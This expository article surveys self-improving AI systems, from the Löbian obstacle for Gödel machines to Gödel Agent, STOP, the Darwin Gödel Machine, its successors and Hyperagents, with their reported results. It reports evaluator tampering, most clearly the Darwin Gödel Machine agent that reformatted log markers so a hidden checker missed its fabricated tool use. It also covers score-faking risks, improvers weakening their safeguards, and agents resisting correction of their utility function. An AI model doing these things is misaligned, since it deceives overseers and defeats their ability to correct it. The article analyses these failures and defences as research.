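
$$\Box_T\, \varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

which means that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. Now let $\varphi$ be the statement that 0 equals 1. Since this is false, the formula amounts to a guarantee that $T$ never proves it, or in other words that $T$ is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

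A later theorem by the logician Martin Löb extends the problem to other statements. If $T$ proves the formula for some statement $\varphi$, it must also prove $\varphi$ itself. Suppose the agent could prove, for every possible action, that if the action is provably as good as the fallback, then it is as good. The agent could then prove that every action is as good as the fallback, including the most disastrous one. An agent with sound axioms therefore cannot use the second line of the argument. It may be unable to justify an obviously safe successor, such as a copy of itself with a slightly faster proof checker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the *Löbian obstacle*.

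Simply adding the missing trust as an extra axiom makes the agent's axioms inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed even later. So it waits, and because the same reasoning applies at every later step, it never presses the button.

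For a Gödel machine, the obstacle affects both sides of the target theorem. On the left side, the machine can't show that a new Gödel machine with the same axioms would make only good rewrites. On the right side, it can't prove that its present axioms are consistent. From inconsistent axioms it is possible to prove anything, so an inconsistent machine might stumble on a "proof" in favor of the best possible rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine cannot rule out this lucky accident, it can't prove that any given rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. (The example machine could, but only because the delay of 10,000 cycles limited what even the best later rewrite could earn.)

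The global optimality theorem is still correct, because it assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent and doesn't require the machine to prove it. The theorem applies to any rewrites a Gödel machine makes, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will make any. Rewrites with a more direct justification remain possible. The obstacle mainly blocks the general argument that a successor is trustworthy because it also requires proofs. A long series of self-improvements would seem to need that argument.

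Logicians have found partial ways around this obstacle. One is to start with a strong set of axioms, $T_7$, that can prove the reliability of a weaker set, $T_6$, which can do the same for $T_5$, and so on. An agent that starts with $T_7$ can justify only seven rewrites this way. Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence in which each set of axioms can prove the next reliable for a limited class of statements, such as that the AI does not destroy the world before a given time. This lets the simpler agent rewrite itself any number of times, but Fallenstein and Soares could not extend their result to Gödel machines.

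Other proposals change the agent's logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses a nonstandard notion of when an agent may assert a statement, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

### A utility function written by people

People write the utility function that a Gödel machine uses to judge all its rewrites, though they don't approve the rewrites one by one. The proof requirement protects this function whether or not it is good. If the designers of the example machine wanted it to do its tasks well but wrote a function that counts only finished tasks, the machine will tend to keep changes that make it faster and more careless. Everitt and colleagues concede that safety against self-modification is of little use if the original utility function is bad.

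It may also be hard to correct the utility function later. A patch that makes the machine slow down and check its work counts as a loss under the old function, so a realistic agent has a reason to resist it. For the same reason, such an agent may remove a procedure its designers added to revise its utility function as it learns, or one that makes it explore when exploring lowers its expected utility.

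Everitt and colleagues still regard learning values from people as a promising approach. Designers could write a utility function that depends from the start on what people turn out to want. Learning more about people's wishes would then help the agent achieve its existing goal, so it would have no reason to stop learning. But the designers would still have to specify what counts as evidence of those wishes, and the agent would preserve any mistake in that specification too.

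### Attempts to build one

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, discusses his work towards one. He had built Sleight, a programming system in which a running program can inspect and change itself at any of about 50 million points per second on an ordinary desktop computer. He was still working on a description of the system's operation that a program running on it could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He doubted that anyone could just start such a machine and wait for results, and thought its builders might have to test and correct it as it grew, as people do with children.

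Proofs have become easier to obtain since then, because language models can write them and a small, trusted program can check them. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system of this kind, built as a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs). Each level can propose changes to how the level above runs it. The system accepts a change only with a machine-checked proof that the result is a *conservative extension*, which broadly means that it adds new behavior without disturbing what already worked. For example, the system accepted a rule that applying a number to other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

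As in a Gödel machine, the gate's own policy can change. Any change to it has to pass the gate one level up, while the program that checks the proofs remains trusted throughout. But Amin's gate requires much less than a target theorem does. Whether a change is a conservative extension depends only on the interpreter, so the proof needs no axioms about the outside world, and the change doesn't have to make the system better at a task.

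Most builders of self-rewriting systems have given up on proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical systems now rely on statistical estimates and benchmark results, and this includes several that keep Gödel's name, such as Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

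## Gödel Agent: an agent that rewrites its running code

Like a Gödel machine, Gödel Agent can rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that does the rewriting, but it doesn't have to prove anything first. A language model reads the program and writes a change, which then takes effect. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to remove the hand-written improvement routine that earlier self-improving agents relied on. They wrote a single program that takes itself as input, rather than adding a second routine to improve the first. They presented the work at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

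### A function that calls itself

In an agent with a fixed routine, a learning algorithm $I$ improves a policy $\pi$, which is the code that solves the tasks:

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t), \qquad r_t = U(\mathcal{E}, \pi_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the task environment, for example a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The utility function $U$ computes the score $r_t$ that the policy earns there in round $t$. In Gödel Agent, the learning algorithm is part of its own output:

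$$\pi_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g)$$

The new symbol $g$ is a goal written in ordinary language. $I$ now has a subscript because it can change between rounds. $U$ has no subscript in either formula, so the standard is formally the same in every round. $U$ also takes only the policy as input, so an edit to the learning algorithm gets no score of its own and counts as an improvement only if later policies score higher.

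The program begins by reading its own code and measuring the initial policy. It then calls a function that asks the language model what to do next. The model can choose from four basic actions:

1. *Inspect* the agent's code, by reading the variables, functions and classes that Python currently holds in memory.
2. *Interact* with the environment, which runs the policy on the tasks and returns a score.
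3. *Update* the code of the policy or of the learning algorithm.
4. *Continue*, which calls the same function again.

The model can take these actions in any order and can add new ones. An update may replace the function before it calls itself, so each round can run a procedure that the model wrote in the previous round.

Programmers call this kind of replacement *monkey patching*. In Python, a function's name is a label that points to code in memory, and a running program can point the label at something else. If the program assigns new code to the name "solver", later calls to solver run the new code without a restart. The source file on disk doesn't change, so restarting the program would normally bring back the original version. An intermediate version survives only if a copy of it is saved.

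### Which decisions the agent makes

Yin and colleagues give the model "full access to global variables, functions, and modules" in the goal prompt and ask it to keep getting better at solving tasks. The model decides what to change, and whether to work on the solver or on the code that improves the solver. It can also end the run early; a complete run in the experiments had 30 rounds.

The model also decides whether a change was good, because the program has no acceptance gate. Suppose the solver gets 36 of 128 problems right (0.28), and an edit lowers this to 13 (0.10). A strict gate would compare the two scores and discard the edit. In Gödel Agent, the edit is already running when the model sees the lower score. The model may repair the edit, restore the old code or build on the new code, and the program has no rule that favors any of these.

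The published algorithm has no step for rolling back regressions, although Yin and colleagues write on the project's web page that the system does so. In the paper, they write only that the agent can revert to an earlier algorithm. In the goal prompt, they advise the model to backtrack if a bug persists and to try other methods if performance doesn't improve. To restore old code, the model first has to find it, most likely in the run history that the agent keeps in memory.

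People chose the tasks, the correct answers, the utility function, the language models and the first version of all the code. They also put some of their own ideas about agent design into the goal prompt, including debate between models, stepping back to general principles, and assigning roles. All three are among the hand-designed methods that Gödel Agent was later compared with.

Yin and colleagues overstate the model's control when they describe their system as the first self-improving agent in which language models determine the utility function. In the experiments, the utility was a benchmark score, and the model determined only how to respond to it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and similar systems may still rely on a fixed procedure for generating and evaluating changes. This is a fair description of how Gödel Agent evaluates changes,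 but the agent could edit its procedure for generating them.

### Could it change its own score?

The utility function was fixed only by convention. In the published algorithm, the call to $U$ is inside the function that carries out the model's actions, which the agent can rewrite, so an edit could have made it return a perfect score whatever the solver did. The goal prompt asks the model not to change any function's interface, meaning its inputs and the form of its output, but a function that always returns 1.0 can have the same interface as one that measures the solver's performance. Yin and colleagues describe no separate process or write protection for the score. They report no tampering but don't describe checking for it.

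In this respect Gödel Agent is closer to Eurisko before Lenat's repair than to the success-story algorithm, whose policy had no instruction that could write to the reward total.

The published results were better protected against faked scores than the self-improvement loop was. The agent improved itself on a validation set of 128 questions, or 32 for one of the benchmarks, while the reported scores come from separate test sets of 800 and 166 questions. An agent that had only faked its validation score would have done badly on the final test, provided it couldn't tamper with that test too, but the false score could already have misdirected 30 rounds of edits.

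### Results with models from 2024

GPT-4o wrote the edits, and in the main experiments the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the benchmark questions. The initial policy was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. The benchmarks were DROP (reading comprehension), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages), MMLU (questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Yin and colleagues compared the results with seven hand-designed methods and with Meta Agent Search, in which a language model designs agents under a fixed routine. They took the baseline scores from the earlier paper on Meta Agent Search.

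| | DROP (F1 score) | MGSM (%) | MMLU (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, the starting point | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Best hand-designed method on each benchmark | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent, restricted to GPT-3.5 | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent, no restrictions | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

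Gödel Agent's lead over Meta Agent Search is clear only in mathematics. On MMLU and GPQA, the lead is about one point or less, with a margin of error of about three points. However, a full run of 30 self-improvements cost about $15 with Gödel Agent, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

The last row is higher mainly because the agent began sending some of the questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. The agent did answer more questions correctly, so this wasn't evaluator tampering. But the score didn't penalize using a bigger model, so it could rise without any improvement in the agent's design. To make the comparison fair, Yin and colleagues had to forbid this kind of edit in the main experiments.

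The best policies were mostly combinations of known methods. For MGSM, the agent had GPT-3.5 produce five step-by-step solutions, with an instruction to verify each step, and took the most common answer. One hand-designed baseline that also votes among several chains of thought scored only 28.2 on MGSM. The agent's version adds details such as a requirement that the answer be an integer, and Yin and colleagues don't isolate which of these details produced the gain. The GPQA policy also votes among five answers, but it requests them at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the vote can't have added much.

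The agent made a bolder change in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After six failed attempts to improve a solver that used a language model, it dropped the model and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. In other runs it kept the model and added code to check the answers. Yin and colleagues also report that the agent edited the improvement code itself, adding more detailed error traces, parallel processing and better logs, and removing redundant code. These repairs are sensible, but they aren't a new way of finding improvements.

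These results come from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in 2024, and far stronger models have appeared since. In the Game of 24, runs that started from weak policies did not overtake runs that started from Tree of Thoughts, an established prompting method. Yin and colleagues attributed this to the limits of the language models and expected better models to be more inventive.

### How often the agent damaged itself

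To measure robustness, Yin and colleagues collected statistics from 100 runs on MGSM:

| Event | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The run ended early by accident | 4 |
| Performance dropped temporarily | 92 |
| The final policy was worse than the initial one | 14 |

One run can appear in more than one row. The runs that ended early typically did so because the agent made a faulty edit to its own improvement function and could no longer continue.

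In the sixth round of one published run on MGSM, the agent replaced the language model with a short program that looked for English keywords in the question. If it found "sum" or "total", it added up all the numbers, and if it found none of its keywords, it answered 0. This program would fail most word problems, and nearly all of those in other languages. By the fourteenth round the agent was using a language model again. In the twentieth, it described its new prompt in a code comment as a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline", a meaningless phrase, so the agent's stated reasons for a change did not always help in judging its quality.

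The program had some protection against crashes. When an action caused an error, the program stopped the current sequence and passed the error message to the next round. Removing this feature lowered the MGSM score from 64.2 to 49.4, and removing only the step in which the model reasons before acting lowered it to 50.8. But error handling can't catch a solver that runs without errors and gives wrong answers, so the model had to detect that failure itself by reading the score.

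### STOP: improving an improver under a fixed utility

A year earlier, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had also applied a self-improving program to itself, but with a fixed standard for judging the result. The program, called an improver, takes a solution $s$ to some task, a utility function $u$ and a language model $L$, and returns a solution that should be better. The first improver, $I_0$, prompts the model for several candidates and returns the one with the highest utility.

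An improver is itself a piece of code, so another improver can work on it. For that it needs a score, which Zelikman and colleagues call the *meta-utility*:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

This is the average quality of the solutions that improver $I$ produces on a fixed set of tasks, $D$. If it brings three tasks to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, its meta-utility is 0.6. Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

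$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

STOP therefore scores the improvement code directly, while Gödel Agent scores only the solver. However, the model can still rewrite some of STOP's selection rules, because the code that compares candidates and chooses one is part of the improver. The outer loop adopts whatever the improver returns. After ten rounds, one improver was keeping its three best solutions instead of one and varying how exploratory its next attempts were.

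| | Gödel Agent | STOP |
|---|---|---|
| What the system edits | The solver and the improvement code | The improvement code |
| What the score measures | The solver | The improver |
| What decides whether a change stays | The language model's judgment | The current improver's code, using the meta-utility |
| What ends the run | The model can stop it | A set number of rounds |

Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP on a puzzle in which a program has to predict whether a hidden subset of a string's bits contains an odd number of ones, using examples that include some wrong labels. Average performance on new instances rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved by 3 percent or more. GPT-3.5 was more likely to write edits that damaged the improver, and sometimes the loop selected an improver that returned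 its input unchanged, which ended progress. All three models had the same fixed standard, so that standard was not enough to make self-improvement work.

An improver that GPT-4 developed on this puzzle also helped with other tasks. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it reached 75 percent without further self-improvement, compared with 21 percent for the first improver. So at least some of what the system learned was about improving programs in general. Yin and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

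A fixed utility can still contain mistakes. An early version of the scoring code assumed that predictions would be in an array of a certain shape, and a solution that returned a different shape scored over 1000 percent accuracy. Some of the model-generated improvers also weakened the safeguards around them.

### What control over acceptance bought

Gödel Agent had no gate, so it could pass through bad versions on the way to better ones. A strict gate would have blocked the edits behind the 92 temporary drops, yet 86 of the 100 runs ended no worse than they began. The better versions may have depended on the bad ones, or the agent may simply have lost a few rounds and recovered. Yin and colleagues did not run the agent with a gate added or with its improvement code frozen, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the lack of a gate or the ability to rewrite that code contributed to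 the scores.

The drawbacks are easier to see. The 14 runs that finished worse than they started had a better policy at the beginning than at the end. A few lines of code that the agent couldn't modify could have saved the best-scoring version and returned it at the end. This would have prevented most of these failures, but not all, because luck alone can easily shift a score on 128 questions by four points.

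The agent's own history was the nearest thing it had to an archive, and also the main source of cost because it kept growing. Yin and colleagues suggest a forgetting mechanism to reduce this cost. Forgetting would also make it harder to return to an earlier version, unless the old code was stored elsewhere.

Later designs reverse some of these decisions. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) lets a language model rewrite its strategy for choosing which versions to keep, but loads the code that runs the top level from a template the model cannot edit, and keeps evaluation outside the editable code. The template prevents a faulty edit from destroying the top-level code, which happened in the runs that ended early. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps an archive of earlier agents, so a bad edit ends one branch instead of spoiling the whole run.

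*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of being able to restore an earlier version, using programs that must check a user's permission before acting. In 14 cases, the running program had become unsafe and both of its proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the running program left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original made all 14 safe, because the original had been correct from the start. Old versions still need to be retested, however, because their stored scores can become outdated. When the permission rules changed, selection by stored scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although the archive contained a correct one every time.

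## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a fixed loop written by people

Gödel Agent kept a single running program and used the language model to judge each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working version it produces and follows rules written by people to choose which one to modify next. Zhang and colleagues published the design in 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It has become the standard example of agents that can rewrite themselves but can't change the loop they run in.

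### What the agents could edit

A run starts with one deliberately simple coding agent, a language model with two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views files and overwrites them entirely. The agent's tools, prompts and workflow are Python code that it can change, but the model stays frozen.

The loop follows the same cycle as the earlier bug-fixing example, with one extra step. After the loop picks a parent, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and the task's hidden tests. o1 then proposes one improvement to the agent, worded like a feature request to a software project. The parent implements the request in a copy of its own code.

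Because editing an agent is a coding task, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also be better at improving itself.

People wrote o1's prompt, which requires improvements that would help with any software project. Since o1 sees the hidden tests, it could in principle pass answers to the agents. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

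### How the loop picks a parent

Parent selection depends on an agent's score, $\alpha_i$, and on $n_i$, the number of its children that can still edit code. Each agent gets a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 0.5. The second falls to 1/2 once an agent has one working child and to 1/3 once it has two, which moves the search toward less-explored agents.

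Suppose that agents X, Y and Z from the earlier example, with scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, have four, one and no working children:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Working children | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| First factor (score) | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Second factor (children) | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Weight | 0.100 | 0.134 | 0.047 |
| Chance of becoming the parent | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
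| Chance if none had children | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

X has the best score, but Y is now the most likely parent. Z's chance of selection has nearly tripled, although its score hasn't changed. Every agent with a score below 1 can still be selected.

Broken children don't count toward $n_i$, which works against the formula's purpose. If X produced ten more children and none of them could edit code, its weight would stay the same, whereas ten working children would lower it.

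### Which children survive, and how much testing they get

A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, regardless of its score. In the main run, 51.3 percent of the children met these conditions.

That run used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that people had checked for solvability. Every child first attempted 10 tasks to show whether it still worked at all, and those that did attempted 50 more. If an agent then scored above 40 percent and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted another 140, for a total of 200.

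This saves a lot of money. At about $350 for 60 tasks, testing 80 children on 200 tasks each would have cost over $90,000. The whole run cost about $22,000. But the scores differ in precision. A score of 50 percent has a standard error of about 6 points after 60 tasks and 3.5 points after 200, and parent selection does not adjust for the difference.

The agents could not change any of these rules. Zhang and colleagues write that the process of maintaining the archive and selecting parents "is fixed and not modifiable by the DGM". They kept it fixed because of cost, not safety. Testing one change to an agent takes 60 tasks, but testing one change to the loop takes at least one complete run, which lasted about two weeks. Comparing ten selection rules with one run each would have cost about $220,000. They left changes to the loop for future work, and some of them later took this up in *Hyperagents*.

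The Darwin Gödel Machine paper's discussion of safety also suggests including a part that the system cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and could halt it. Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code for a similar reason about forty years earlier.

### Results with models from 2024

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the code changes and attempted the SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks in Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

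The best agent scored 38.0 percent on a subset of 50 tasks during the Polyglot search, but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. A drop is expected when a loop picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck.

One of the agents' best changes gave the editing tool a command to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and many later improvements built on that version. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, so a rule that rejected any agent scoring below its parent would have discarded both.

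Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the design by removing or replacing them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

In the second row, agents still change, but their improvements aren't used to make later edits. This version improved at first and then leveled off. Without an archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot, because one bad edit harmed every later version.

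The last row is a fairer test of the selection rule, since it replaces the rule with a sensible alternative. Always choosing the best agent lowered performance about as much as freezing the editor did. So in these experiments, a few lines of code that people wrote and the agents couldn't change contributed roughly as much as self-modification. The comparison is rough, since ten points on the Polyglot subset is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system on that subset averaged 40.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

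Some of the improvements carried over to other settings. The agent from the SWE-bench run reached 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the first agent. The agent from the Polyglot run did less well; with two other models, it beat the first agent on Polyglot by just over one point, which could easily be chance.

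These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, which released the benchmark, called it increasingly contaminated and recommended a different one.

### The agent that removed the markers

When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its output as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it made up a test run in which six tests passed. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, reports on its web page *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the fake log stayed in the agent's context and the agent later took it as evidence that its code had passed.

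Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150 iterations to test whether the system could fix this fault. The agents could edit their own code as before, including the lines that wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that invented a tool call tended to imitate these markers, so a checking program searched the model's text for them. The agents couldn't see the checker while editing, and their instructions were not to change the markers.

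Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without invented tool use. If the log had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, and later versions tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool result from the output if the tool hadn't run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. One replaced the markers with a differently formatted record that still listed each tool's name, input and result. The checker then found no markers in the model's text, so it reported no invented tool use, although the model was still inventing it.

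This was evaluator tampering, even though the evaluator was hidden and unchanged. The evaluator relied on evidence produced by the agent's own code, which the agent could edit. Eurisko's H59 had exploited a similar weakness by falsifying the record of discoverers.

The tampering agent ranked above the honest one, so the score didn't reveal the problem. People found it by examining the code changes. Sakana AI credits the archive, which keeps each agent's full lineage, so a reviewer could trace the perfect score to a particular edit. The edit alone doesn't show whether the model meant to evade the checker. A comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format, which would be a routine improvement in a program that didn't depend on the markers.

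Zhang and colleagues saw this behavior more often when the agents could read the checker, so hiding it helped somewhat. A sandbox that kept its own log of the commands that ran, outside the agent's code, would give stronger protection. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the main experiments, but Wang and colleagues later found tampering in the released records.

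### A better rule for choosing parents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's parent selection assumes that agents with high coding scores will also produce high-scoring descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology that includes Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They compared each agent's own score with the best score that any of its descendants reached. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

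Their alternative is to rate an agent by its whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. If $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, the rating is the share of all tests that its members have passed:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} n_{\text{pass}}(b)}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} \left[n_{\text{pass}}(b) + n_{\text{fail}}(b)\right]}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity, the expected quality of the best agent a clade will produce by the end of the search. The hat marks the formula as an estimate. This estimate's correlation with the descendants' best score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even after the researchers left out the most successful branch to avoid circular reasoning.

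The two rules can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Suppose P and Q each have two children, and each agent has attempted 20 tasks:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the agent itself | 12 | 9 |
| Passed by its first child | 8 | 13 |
| Passed by its second child | 7 | 14 |
| Own score | 12/20 = 0.60 | 9/20 = 0.45 |
| Pooled score of the clade | 27/60 = 0.45 | 36/60 = 0.60 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose P almost twice as often as Q, because both have two working children and P's own score is higher. By the pooled score, Q is the better parent. Either rule can also choose Q's strong children directly, so the more important difference is that the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule does not factor in the two edits that made P worse.

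A score from a few tests may be misleading, so the system uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing known options against uncertain ones, instead of picking the agent with the highest pooled score. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near that agent's pooled score, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when an agent has few tests and narrows as they accumulate. Early in a search, Q would beat P in about 95 percent of draws. P would win more often if each agent had only a few tests behind it.

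Wang and colleagues also changed how the loop allocates tests. Their system assigns one task at a time, rather than giving each new agent a full batch, and favors agents that have done well so far. It creates a new agent only when the archive is small compared with the number of tests run, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

They compared the two systems using the same initial agents, newer models and 800 tests per run:

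| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks (start: 40.0%) | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Processor time for SWE-bench | 1,231 hours | 517 hours |
| Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor time for Polyglot | 2,385 hours | 347 hours |

The gain in accuracy is about two tasks on each benchmark, so it is weak evidence for the new rule. The reduction in time is much larger, but it comes at least partly from running edits and tests in parallel. In a longer run with 8,000 tests, the new system raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent.

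The name also reflects a theorem that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew each clade's true metaproductivity, which a real system can only estimate. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use no resources.

Pooling also makes tampering more damaging. An agent that raises its score by removing markers becomes a more likely parent under either rule. Under the pooled rule, its false passes also count for every one of its ancestors, so the search would select those ancestors more often too.

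### Fixed loops in late 2026

People have continued to improve the parts of the loop that agents can't edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the pooled selection rule but changed what a parent sees before it edits itself. The parent may see two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at a task the parent failed, instead of a single failure. With the same number of tests and edits, this raised an agent's score on a Polyglot subset from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

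The Huxley-Gödel Machine's gains on Polyglot didn't carry over to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where its agent's score fell from 16.7 to 13.3 percent. The new system's agent rose to 26.7 percent. A fixed evaluator can therefore give high scores to changes that are of little use elsewhere, even when nobody tampers with it.

Such systems still help much stronger models. As a baseline, Iacob and colleagues ran a search with the pooled rule and a fixed evaluator, using GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, another software benchmark. This search raised the share of unseen tasks solved at low reasoning effort from 68.8 to 75.0 percent.

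AIDE², from the company Weco AI, extends the approach from coding agents to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent has a fixed budget to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop judges it by a private grade on data the research agent never sees. Every research agent gets the same budget, so none can earn a better grade just by using a larger one.

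The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the new agent has the highest private grade so far, and the next rewrite starts from that agent. In an eight-day run, 7 of 99 rewrites passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. On a separate set of programming problems, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often an agent found speedups that appeared in an isolated test but not in real use. The rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the engineers' agent. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent and the engineers' agent differed by just three, but the fall from 55 percent is harder to attribute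 to chance.

The agents had some influence over the private grade. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, which seems right, because the old script gave no credit for cases the agent had solved. But part of the rise in the grade may come from the repaired script, and code that can repair a grader might also be able to corrupt it. The results on outside benchmarks don't have this problem.

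AIDE² did rewrite one set of selection rules, which the research agent uses to choose which of its solutions to work on next. The first agent always built on its best solution. The final one divides its effort among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. People wrote the outer loop, which still builds only on the best agent, much like the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that scored 39.7 percent instead of 50.0.

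The agent that did the rewriting also stayed the same throughout the run. In a follow-up experiment, Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to an agent from the middle of the run and compared it with the engineers' agent, in three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, so the experiment doesn't show that the improved agent was better at improving other agents.

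## Hyperagents: letting the system choose which agents to build on

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the prompt that specified what each agent should improve and the formula for choosing the next parent. In *Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026 and revised that November, the agents decide what to improve. In a smaller experiment in an appendix, they also write the rule for choosing parents.

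### One program for both jobs

Skill at a task such as paper review doesn't imply skill at editing agents, so Zhang and colleagues split the two jobs between a task agent and a meta agent, each with its own code. Both are part of a single Python program, which they call a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code, so it can change how it makes later changes.

The loop around this program, including the archive, comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

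In the starting program, the task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. The meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a single instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The instruction does not suggest looking at past test results, although they are available.

An appendix to the revised paper lists what the agents could and couldn't change:

| The agents could edit | People kept fixed |
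|---|---|
| Prompts and the code that reads the model's answers | The evaluator |
| Tools | The task data |
| Memory and logs | The language models |
| Error handling and control flow | The number of turns in a run |
| The number and order of model calls, within a time limit | Parent selection, except in one experiment |

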